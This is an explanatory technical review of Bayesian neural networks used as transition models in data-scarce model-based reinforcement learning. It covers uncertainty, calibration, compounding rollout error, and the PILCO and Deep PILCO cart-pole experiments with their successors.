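# Bayesian neural networks as transition models in reinforcement learning with little data

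## What a transition model does and what a Bayesian neural network adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the system's state, such as the position and speed of a cart, and picks an action, such as a push on the cart. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, or return. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the observed states, actions and rewards. Model-based methods first fit a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then use its predictions to improve the policy. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) can serve as the transition model. It has a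 probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and the spread of its predictions can show where the data does not yet determine the next state.

### The loop, and why data runs short

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the model-based cycle out as an algorithm. Without the recalibration step that was their own addition, it goes like this:

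1. Run the agent on the real system for an episode, from a starting state to a fixed time limit.
2. Add every transition (state, action, next state) to the dataset.
3. Fit the transition model to the dataset.
4. Improve the policy inside the model, then return to step 1.

Methods differ most in step 4. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, sort them into four families. Planning methods keep no explicit policy and use the model to search for good actions while acting. Analytic gradient methods adjust the policy by sending gradients back through rollouts, which are simulated trajectories in which the model takes each predicted state as its next input. Value expansion methods use rollouts to improve estimates of future reward. Dyna-style methods train a model-free learner on experience simulated by the model.

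In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used this cycle to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle robot, to race around a track without a physics simulator. They first drove it by joystick for one minute to collect starting data. In each round after that, the robot drove under its current policy, then a computing cluster refitted the model (an ensemble of separately trained networks) and retrained the policy. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and peaked after eleven, averaging 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the controller that had supplied the starting data. Some of the speed came from controlled slipping in the corners, which is hard to write into a simulator by hand.

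Eleven minutes is little data by the standards of reinforcement learning, but collecting more can be difficult. A robot collects data only in real time and can damage itself while exploring. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, time and danger as the obstacles to collecting data in the real world. Collecting data from industrial plants and patients is harder still. *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* (Karacelik, 2025) reviews applications to boilers, hydraulic turbines, a plasma jet and an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin. The pancreas study used virtual patients because an untrained policy could give a real person dangerous doses. Karacelik also found that baselines vary from study to study and that few studies analyse reliability, so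 the number of applications is weak evidence that the Bayesian part helped.

Such experiments are better compared by number of transitions than by minutes of data, because control rates differ. One minute at 100 control steps per second yields 6,000 transitions, while ten 25-step episodes on the cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart must swing a pole upright and hold it there, yield 250. "Scarce" can reasonably mean anything from a few dozen transitions to a few thousand. Even these counts overstate how much information the data contains, since consecutive transitions lie close together and leave most of the state space unvisited.

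### From one network to a distribution over networks

The cart-pole has four state variables and one action, so a network with two hidden layers of 50 units has 3,054 weights, the adjustable numbers that turn inputs into outputs. Twenty-five transitions supply only 100 target values. Many different settings of the weights fit those values equally well, and ordinary training returns one of them without indicating that the others exist. Frauenknecht and colleagues observe that networks trained this way tend to overfit the sparse data at the start of learning, and they give this as the reason for the general preference for Bayesian networks.

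A BNN treats the weights $w$ as uncertain quantities. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out the general recipe, which carries over to transitions with little change. Let $D$ be the dataset of $N$ transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$, and let $f_w(s,a)$ be the network's output for state $s$ and action $a$. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data, often a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded next states under a given set of weights. If the system adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, it is

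$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(s'_i \mid f_w(s_i, a_i),\, \sigma^2\big).$$

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,p(D \mid w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Weights that predict the recorded transitions well gain probability, and the rest lose it. For a new state and action, the posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

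$$p(s' \mid s, a, D) = \int p(s' \mid s, a, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(s' \mid s, a, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim p(w \mid D).$$

A computer can calculate the sum on the right by drawing $M$ sets of weights, evaluating the network once with each, and pooling the $M$ predicted distributions.

The posterior is hard to compute because of its denominator, $p(D)$. For the small cart-pole network, $p(D)$ is an integral over 3,054 dimensions with no closed form, so practitioners approximate the posterior. They may fit a simple distribution to it, sample from it with a long random walk, or leave dropout (the random switching-off of units) running at prediction time. Arbel and colleagues warn that when exact inference is infeasible, performance depends heavily on both the approximation and the prior. The prior matters most on small datasets. With no data the posterior equals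 the prior, and with 25 transitions the prior still dominates the posterior for most weights. Yet the prior is hard to choose, because hardly anyone has a considered opinion about what a single weight should be.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two kinds of uncertainty can make the pooled prediction wide. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system or the measurements and remains however much data is collected, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data.

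Take a cart whose wheels slip a little, so that the same push gives a slightly different speed each time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Draw four sets of weights from the posterior. For a push that the dataset covers well, the four networks predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s. For a push twice as hard, which nobody has tried, they predict 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 2.6. The variance of the pooled prediction splits into two terms,

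$$\mathrm{Var}(s') = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big[f_w(s,a)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

which come to 0.01 + 0.005 for the familiar push and 0.01 + 0.30 for the untried one. A few dozen trials of the hard push would bring the 0.30 close to zero and leave the 0.01 where it was. An agent can use the difference: the large epistemic term marks a place to explore, or a place where the policy should not rely on the model.

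Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that researchers use the two terms in different ways. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examines a common version of the split that measures uncertainty by entropy, and cites studies in which the two parts rise and fall together. It also cites reports that the epistemic part can shrink as a network grows, even when the gaps in the training data remain.

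A BNN transition model also assumes that a single fixed function produced all the data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that drift through wear or changing loads, using Gaussian processes, a Bayesian regression method over functions that is strong on small datasets. When the system drifts, old transitions keep the epistemic variance small while the prediction error grows, because the variance reflects the amount of data but not its age. A BNN fitted to all past data has the same problem.

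### Calibration and sharpness

Whether the predicted spread deserves any trust is an empirical matter, and the basic test is calibration. A calibrated 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time. For a continuous state variable, let $F_{s,a}$ be the predicted cumulative distribution of the next state, so that $F^{-1}_{s,a}(p)$ is the value below which the model places probability $p$. Malik and colleagues call the model calibrated if

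$$P\big(S' \le F^{-1}_{S,A}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

In words, 10% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% point, half fall below the predicted median, and the same holds at every other level.

The reliability curve checks this on test transitions that played no part in the fitting. Pick levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and for each one compute $\hat p_j$, the fraction of outcomes that fell below the predicted $p_j$ point. Plotting $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$ gives a straight diagonal for a calibrated model. The calibration loss condenses the plot into one number, the sum of squared gaps:

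$$\mathrm{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat p_j - p_j)^2.$$

Suppose a model has 20 test transitions, and at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 the observed fractions are 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. The loss is 0.065. The curve is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence: the interval from the 10% point to the 90% point should hold 80% of outcomes but holds 50%. With only 20 transitions, however, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected squared gap of $p(1-p)/20$ at each level, for a total expected loss of about 0.043. Scarce data therefore makes a model harder to check as well as harder to fit.

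Being Bayesian does not guarantee a good curve. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, show a BNN forecasting a time series with most points outside its 90% interval. They attribute such failures to approximate inference and to models that cannot express the true distribution. They also compared an approximate BNN with the much simpler Bayesian linear regression on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. Before any correction, the BNN had lower average error on five datasets, higher on two, and the same on one, but its calibration error was worse on all eight. A model can therefore predict more accurately and still have worse error bars. These were ordinary regression problems, not control tasks, but the datasets are about the right size for reinforcement learning with little data.

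Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecast can be calibrated without using any information about the current state. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this with a simulated weather problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues the distribution the outcome is drawn from. The "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense defined above.

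The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in sharpness, the narrowness of their predicted distributions. Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness by the average predicted variance, which is 1 for the ideal forecaster and 2 for the climatological one. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because shrinking the intervals makes any forecast sharper.

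A transition model that ignored its inputs would be as useless as the climatological forecast, because it would predict the same next-state distribution for every action and so give no reason to prefer one. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in model-based reinforcement learning, and they prove, for discrete states, that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy. An input-blind model calibrated on one policy's data can get that policy's average value right, but it would assign the same value to every other policy, so it could not be used to compare policies, which is the model's purpose.

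A milder version of the problem is more likely in practice. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) and *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) both distinguish average calibration from calibration within groups of inputs. A cart-pole model could be overconfident when the pole is near upright and underconfident when it hangs down, and the two errors could cancel in the overall calibration curve. The stricter test requires calibration within every sufficiently large group, but a few hundred transitions seldom provide enough data in each group to run it.

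### Errors over a rollout

Everything so far concerns a single step. In a rollout each prediction becomes the next input, so an error at one step enters the next and may grow there. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the result. Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step error anywhere. Let $K$ be the growth factor, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Then the error after $n$ steps satisfies

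$$\delta(n) \le \Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} K^i = \Delta\,\frac{K^n - 1}{K - 1} \quad (K \ne 1).$$

The proof follows the intuition. At each step the error already present grows by at most a factor of $K$, and the model adds at most $\Delta$ of new error. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a growth factor of 1.1, the bound after 25 steps is 0.98. If the state variable ranges over about one unit, a model that was accurate to 1% has lost track of it completely by the end of a short episode. Small changes in the growth factor matter a great deal:

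| Growth factor per step | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 4.72 |

These are worst cases, though Asadi and colleagues show that deterministic linear systems can reach them. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors grow in trained networks. One of their tests used a small linear system whose stability they could set. On stable systems the error soon levelled off, as in the top row of the table. It grew quickly as the system approached instability, and past that point it diverged too fast to plot. Across their experiments, long-range error depended more on the system than on the choice of model. Long-range prediction is therefore likely to be difficult for the cart-pole, where the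 goal is to hold the pole at an unstable balance point.

### Model exploitation, and three things to measure

Using a model to improve a policy adds a problem beyond random error, called model exploitation. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted return, so it favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true return of zero, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with standard deviation 1. The best-looking candidate will have an estimated return of about 2.5, all of it error. Frauenknecht and colleagues express the problem as an inequality, $\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - C$, where $\hat\eta$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the model, $\eta$ is its return on the real system, and $C$ is the most the model can overestimate that return.

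A BNN offers some protection against policies that exploit model errors. A policy that benefits from one network's mistake will tend to do badly under other weights drawn from the posterior, which lowers its average return. Iten and colleagues give this a formal basis for Gaussian process models. They show that the gap between a policy's return in the model and on the system is at most a constant times the epistemic standard deviation accumulated along the trajectory, plus a term for drift. The guarantee holds only while the model's confidence bounds contain the true system. If the posterior is overconfident, the protection fails where the policy search can exploit the model's errors.

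One-step accuracy, rollout accuracy, and policy performance (the return on the real system) are therefore worth measuring separately. One-step accuracy does not necessarily determine rollout accuracy. In the theorem of Asadi and colleagues, $K$ is the smaller of the model's growth factor and the system's. For a system with a growth factor of 1.2, a model with the same factor and a one-step error of 0.01 has a 25-step error bound of 4.72, while a smoother model with a factor of 1.0 and a one-step error of 0.02 has a bound of 0.50. *Live in the Moment* (2022) reports one-step and rollout error separately for a standard model and one adapted to the current policy. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adapted model had much smaller rollout error.

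A policy's performance does not always match its model's accuracy. A model may be badly wrong in states that the final policy never enters without lowering the return. The policy also observes the true state at every real step, so it can correct for errors that would accumulate in a simulated trajectory. A model with excellent average accuracy can still lead to a poor policy if the policy search exploits a single flaw in it. The Mini Wheelbot's lap speed is good evidence about its policy, but it does not show how closely the model predicted wheel slip.

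## Dropout networks on the cart-pole swing-up

An early test of BNN transition models on scarce data took PILCO, which could already learn control tasks in a handful of episodes, and replaced its Gaussian process with a neural network. The task was the cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole starts hanging down. PILCO and its network versions differ in both their policy search and their transition models, so either difference could cause a gap between their learning curves.

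### PILCO

PILCO stands for probabilistic inference for learning control. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, trained one GP for each state variable to predict its change over a single step, $\Delta = s' - s$, from the state and action together, $x = (s, a)$. A GP starts from a kernel, a function that sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. PILCO uses

$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big),$$

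where $\alpha^2$ is the variance of the function before any data and $\ell_i$, the length-scale, is roughly the distance along input $i$ over which the function changes. Fitting chooses these numbers and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. Given $n$ recorded changes $y$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

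$K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ holds those between the new input and each training input. The term subtracted in the variance is the amount by which the data reduces it. With $\alpha^2 = 1$, negligible noise and a single recorded transition, the variance is 0.22 at half a length-scale from that transition and 0.98 at two length-scales. At two length-scales the mean has also fallen most of the way back to zero, so the model predicts almost no change in the state, with nearly its full prior variance.

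To judge a policy, PILCO predicts a whole episode, one step at a time:

1. Begin with a Gaussian distribution over the state, with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$.
2. Work out the actions the policy would take, as a joint Gaussian over state and action.
3. Pass that Gaussian through the GP. The true result is not Gaussian, but PILCO can calculate its mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$ exactly, and it uses the Gaussian that has them.
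4. Add the change to the state: $\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta$ and $\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + \mathrm{cov}[s_t, \Delta_t] + \mathrm{cov}[\Delta_t, s_t]$. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is moment matching. The cost of each predicted state is $1 - \exp(-d^2 / 2\sigma_c^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the tip of the pole to its goal and $\sigma_c$ is 0.25 m in the simulated task, so the cost is 0 at the goal and close to 1 far from it. Because every step has a closed form, PILCO can differentiate the expected cost of the episode with respect to all 305 policy parameters and pass the gradient to a standard optimiser.

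On a real cart-pole, PILCO learned the swing-up from 17.5 seconds of interaction. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) then tested it in simulation from eight random starts. Each episode lasted 2.5 seconds at ten actions per second, which gave 25 transitions. After 15 to 20 seconds of data (150 to 200 transitions), the policies succeeded in about 95% of test runs. The success rate was about 83% with a method of propagating uncertainty that needs less computation. This method approximates the Gaussian process's mean as a straight line around the current state. It tends to underestimate the variance, which makes the policy search more likely to get stuck in poor local solutions.

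Deisenroth and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was needed. They kept the GP's mean and removed only its variance. The full model succeeded in 94.52% of tests and the mean-only model in none. The first episodes use random actions and almost never bring the pole near upright, so the model has to extrapolate to the states that matter. A mean-only model's predictions there are essentially arbitrary. Its simulated trajectories end up far from the goal, where the cost is flat and the gradient gives the search no direction. Because only the variance changed, the result is good evidence that a policy search on a few hundred transitions needs model uncertainty.

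PILCO has two weaknesses that a network might fix. First, its computing time grows quickly. One step of moment matching takes time proportional to the square of both the number of transitions and the number of predicted state variables, and Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation of the GP after 300 data points. Second, PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the uncertainty, although they describe moment matching itself as typically conservative.

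### Dropout as a distribution over weights

*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) introduced Deep PILCO, a method meant to fix both weaknesses. Its network uses dropout, which draws a new mask at each training step. The mask is a pattern of switched-off units, and each unit is off with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Normally all the units are switched back on after training.

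Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown earlier that dropout training is a form of variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the dropout family, each group of weights follows a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one centered on a learned value and one on zero. Drawing a dropout mask is therefore the same as drawing a set of weights from the approximate posterior. If dropout stays on at prediction time, running the network with many masks gives a spread of predictions.

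The dropout rate can add spread to a model's predictions that does not depend on the amount of data, and a high rate can worsen the fit. A model with one weight, $y = wx$, shows both effects. If it is fitted to noise-free data whose true slope is 1, and dropout removes the weight with probability $p$, minimising the average squared error gives $w = 1$. At $x = 1$ the prediction is then 1 with probability $1 - p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $1 - p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For $p = 0.05$ those are 0.95 and 0.22, and for $p = 0.2$ they are 0.80 and 0.40. More data does not change these values. A layer of 200 units averages much of this away, but weaker versions of both effects can remain.

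PILCO's closed-form propagation does not work for a neural network, so Deep PILCO simulates with a set of $K$ sample states, called particles:

1. Draw $K$ particles from the distribution of starting states.
2. Draw $K$ masks, one for each particle, and keep them for the whole rollout.
3. Choose an action for each particle with the policy, and compute its next state with its own mask.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ next states.
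5. Discard those $K$ states and draw $K$ new ones from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. Return to step 3.

Steps 4 and 5 use sampling to reproduce PILCO's moment matching. Andrew McHutchon had earlier tried particles with PILCO's GP without success, and attributed the failure to many local optima. Gal and colleagues responded by drawing a new set of particles at every step of the policy optimisation and by using Adam, an optimiser designed for noisy gradients.

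### Setup and results

The simulated cart and pole each weighed 0.5 kg, and the pole was 0.6 m long. As in Deisenroth and colleagues' simulation, an episode lasted 2.5 seconds and gave 25 transitions. The state had four variables and the action had one, so the network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, had about 42,000 weights. Each episode provided 100 target values. After each episode, Gal and colleagues trained the model for 5,000 optimisation steps and the policy for 1,000, with ten particles per policy step. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and used the best, 0.05, for the comparison with PILCO. Each method began with one episode of random actions. Deep PILCO then ran for 100 episodes and PILCO for 40, because of its running time. After every episode, Gal and colleagues averaged the policy's cost over 50 random starting states. They repeated the experiment four times.

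Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost by episode 26 and later settled at 0.3, compared with 0.4 for PILCO. The first 40 episodes took 5.85 hours on a GPU, while PILCO needed 20.7 hours on a CPU. A model-free deep learning method had needed about 2,500 episodes' worth of data on a similar cart-pole.

Episode 26 corresponds to 650 transitions, three or four times what PILCO needed in Deisenroth and colleagues' simulation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is based on counting successes and the other on comparing costs, and the poles differed in length. Still, the network was clearly less data-efficient, and a lower final cost after many more episodes does not make up for that when data is scarce. The lower final cost also comes from four runs, with a dropout rate chosen on the same task.

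In a further experiment, the model without dropout had not converged to anything sensible after 75 episodes. A dropout rate of 0.2 failed in the same way, and Gal and colleagues suggest that the network underfitted. The failure without dropout resembles that of the mean-only GP, but it is weaker evidence for the value of uncertainty. Removing dropout removes both the spread of predictions and the main protection against overfitting, and the experiment does not show which of these losses caused the failure.

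The other experiment omitted the Gaussian refit (steps 4 and 5), so each particle continued from its own state. The policy learned to swing the pole up and hold it for half a second, then lost control and had to swing it up again. Half of the simulated trajectories went clockwise and half anticlockwise, and this pattern persisted after 100 episodes. The policy was bad even though the model was accurate and had a realistic spread, with simulated trajectories that matched the real ones, including the split into two groups.

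Gal and colleagues explain why the refit helps. Suppose half of the particles have the pole upright at an angle of 0 and the other half have it upright at $2\pi$, having gone round the other way. If the cart is in the middle of the track, every particle has a cost of 0. The fitted Gaussian has mean $\pi$, with the pole hanging straight down, and a standard deviation of about $\pi$. Particles drawn from it have an average cost of about 0.83. The refit thus penalises any policy whose trajectories split, and a split often comes before a loss of control. Particles scattered far from the goal also have almost no gradient, so the optimiser follows the remaining ones. Part of the penalty in this example arises only because angles are measured on a line, since 0 and $2\pi$ are the same position.

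PILCO behaves in much the same way. Deisenroth and colleagues observed that early in learning, its predicted trajectories could split into groups that a single Gaussian described poorly, and that it then found policies that kept the real trajectories together.

### Why only ten episodes

Deep PILCO discarded all but the latest ten episodes, so it never trained on more than 250 transitions at a time. Gal and colleagues attribute this to a difference between GPs and neural networks. A GP becomes more flexible with each data point and can in effect memorise every transition, whereas a network of fixed size has to smooth over all of them. The network also gives an old transition from a failed policy as much weight as a new one from near the goal, so as old episodes accumulate, it fits the data around the current policy less well.

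They first tried keeping all the data and giving old episodes less weight, with the oldest weighted at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.4. None of these settings worked well, and training slowed down because most of each pass over the data went on transitions that hardly counted. They then kept only the last ten episodes. The drawback, as they point out, is that the agent can forget what went wrong in a bad episode and keep repeating it. Discarding data also conflicts with the reason for using a network, which was to handle more data than a GP can. And a posterior fitted only to the last ten episodes can be uncertain about regions the agent visited earlier, because the data from those visits has been deleted.

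### Following one function through a rollout

Deep PILCO addresses PILCO's second weakness by drawing one dropout mask per particle and keeping it for the whole rollout. Each mask represents one possible transition function, and a real system has only one, so a particle should follow the same function throughout. Gal and colleagues list this among the method's advantages over PILCO and say that accurate estimates of future variance require it. A small example shows how much keeping the mask fixed affects the predicted variance, and that the Gaussian refit cancels this effect.

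In a simple example, the state is a single number that begins at zero, and the model predicts that each step adds an unknown constant $b$, whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the simulation follows one sampled function, it draws $b$ once, so after 25 steps the state is $25b$, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If it draws a new $b$ at every step, the state is a sum of 25 independent draws, with variance $25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both simulations give the same distribution for the change at any single step, but their standard deviations for the final state differ by a factor of five.

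The difference comes from one term. For any particle,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(s_t) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, b).$$

When the particle keeps its function, $s_t = tb$, so the covariance is $0.01t$. Adding up the terms gives $\mathrm{Var}(s_t) = 0.01t^2$. With independent errors the covariance is zero, and the variance grows by only 0.01 per step.

We now apply Deep PILCO's steps 4 and 5. Particle $k$ keeps its own bias $b_k$ throughout. After the first step, the particles lie from left to right in order of increasing bias. The refit reduces them to a mean and a standard deviation and draws new particles from that Gaussian. The new particle $k$ is drawn independently of $b_k$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(s_t, b) = 0$ at the start of the next step. This happens at every refit, so the variance grows by 0.01 per step and the standard deviation reaches 0.5 after 25 steps, the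 same as if the mask had changed at every step.

| Steps | One function throughout | New error at each step | One function, with refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The calculation assumes a large number of particles. With ten, the sampled biases do not cancel exactly. Their average, typically about 0.03, shifts the whole cloud of particles in the same direction at every step, so a little of the correlation remains.

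A constant bias is the extreme case. A real network's errors vary across the state space, and a policy corrects some of the drift. If the policy halved the deviation at each step, the long-run standard deviation would be 0.20 with one function and 0.12 with independent errors, a much smaller gap. When the policy controls the system tightly, losing the correlation between errors may do little harm. The loss is likely to matter most early in learning, when the policy cannot yet control the system.

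Consistent functions therefore cannot explain Deep PILCO's final cost of 0.3, because the rollouts that trained its policy did not have them in any useful sense. Only the experiment without the refit followed functions properly, and its policy search failed. Gaussian processes (GPs) can also provide consistent functions. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives an efficient way to draw whole functions from a GP posterior and follow them through a simulation, such as one of a firing neuron.

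### A better optimiser for the same kind of model

*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Probabilistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gamboa Higuera, Meger and Dudek, 2018) kept Deep PILCO's structure, including the Gaussian refit, but changed most of the rest of the method.

| | Gal and colleagues | Gamboa Higuera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in the policy search | 10 | 100 |
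| Random numbers | new at every optimiser step | fixed until the next episode |
| Gradient clipping | none reported | at 1.0 |
| Episodes kept | last 10 | all |
| Dropout | binary, rate chosen by hand | binary at 0.1, or log-normal with learned noise |
| Policy | 50 radial basis functions | 30 radial basis functions, or a deep network |
| GP in the PILCO baseline | standard | sparse-spectrum approximation |

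Log-normal dropout multiplies each unit's output by a random factor between 0 and 1 instead of switching the unit on or off. The factor comes from a truncated log-normal distribution, and training adjusts the amount of noise along with the weights. This removes the need to search for a dropout rate, which is useful when a rate of 0.05 works and 0.2 fails.

The other changes make the policy search more stable. Each estimate of a policy's cost is an average over random particles, so the estimates for two policies tested on different particles can differ by chance. Fixing the random numbers tests every candidate policy on the same draws. The policy can adapt to those particular draws, so Gamboa Higuera and colleagues drew new ones after every episode. Going from 10 particles to 100 cuts the random error in the average by a factor of about three. Clipping limits the size of the gradient, which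 can grow over a rollout just as prediction errors do. A gradient that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step is about 95 times larger after 25 steps.

With these changes the network matched PILCO's data efficiency on the cart-pole. Fixing the random numbers reduced both the number of episodes needed to find a successful policy and the final cost. Every clipping threshold they tried was a large improvement on no clipping. Fixing the random numbers made a bigger difference on a cart with a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and they found no settings that worked with redrawn particles. With fixed random numbers the method converged after 42 episodes, or 126 seconds of data at ten steps per second. PILCO had needed 84 seconds at 13.3 steps per second, so the two methods used similar numbers of transitions, about 1,260 for the network and 1,120 for PILCO. Log-normal dropout also beat binary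 dropout on this task. They also taught a simulated six-legged underwater robot to swim on its side, on its back and in a corkscrew, all within 50 episodes of 20 to 40 seconds.

### How much of the gap was the optimiser

Most of the gap between Deep PILCO and PILCO probably came from the policy search. Gamboa Higuera and colleagues closed the gap while keeping a dropout network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They also kept the data from every episode, which casts doubt on the idea that a network of this size could not fit it all. The policy search's exact share of the gap can't be determined because they changed several other things, including the activation function (which sets how each unit responds to its input) and the treatment of noise. They reported the best results they obtained after some manual tuning, and their PILCO baseline used an approximate GP, which may have made it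 easier to match.

*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence because it kept PILCO's GP and changed only how trajectories were predicted, from moment matching to particles. The paper observes that the network versions were hard to compare with PILCO because they changed both the model and the policy search. The particle version did poorly with ordinary gradients, which are computed by backpropagating the cost through every simulated step. Parmas and colleagues found that the main cause was the gradient's variance, rather than the local optima McHutchon had proposed. The variance was so large that the gradient's direction was close to random, and even millions of particles would not have been enough. They call this the curse of chaos, because over many nonlinear steps a tiny change in the starting state can produce a completely different trajectory.

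Their remedy was to add a likelihood-ratio gradient, which estimates how a change in the policy would alter the probability of the states already simulated, and so doesn't require differentiating through the whole chain. Combining the two kinds of gradient gave accurate estimates with a few hundred particles, and the resulting method matched PILCO. So at least with a GP, replacing moment matching with particles is enough to make PILCO fail even without a BNN, and a better gradient fixes the problem. This suggests that Gal and colleagues' refit helped in large part because it smoothed the gradients, an explanation they had offered alongside the penalty on splitting trajectories.

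Moment matching also has a drawback when different starting states need different actions. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) describes MC-PILCO, which combines a GP with particles and does not refit a Gaussian to them. In one test the cart's starting position was very uncertain, with a variance of 0.5, so the right first push depended on where the cart stood. MC-PILCO's policy swung the pole up from all nine test positions between −2 m and 2 m. PILCO's policy failed from the positions furthest from the centre, because a single Gaussian cannot represent carts going in opposite directions.

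### Gaussian processes and networks on other small tasks

Bogoclu, Vosshall and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Gaussian Covariance Network with Trajectory Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Search*, ran a fuller comparison of three transition models: a standard GP, an ensemble of five networks, and a GP whose kernel parameters come from a network and vary with the input. They used the same type of policy throughout and repeated each experiment 20 times. They combined the last two models with a Gaussian refit like Deep PILCO's and with plain trajectory sampling, in which each particle continues from its own state. They ran the standard GP with trajectory sampling and with PILCO's exact moment matching. The four tasks were a pendulum swing-up, a double pendulum to keep balanced, a single pendulum, and a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Three of the tasks used at most 800 transitions.

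On the swing-up, PILCO tied for best with the ensemble and the hybrid GP, both using trajectory sampling. The hybrid learned fastest. With the refit, the ensemble improved very slowly but nearly caught up in the end. On the double pendulum, a bad policy ends the episode early and so collects little data. Both methods with the refit failed there, the standard GP did moderately well, and the ensemble and the hybrid learned good policies with trajectory sampling. In all four tasks, the ensemble did better without the refit.

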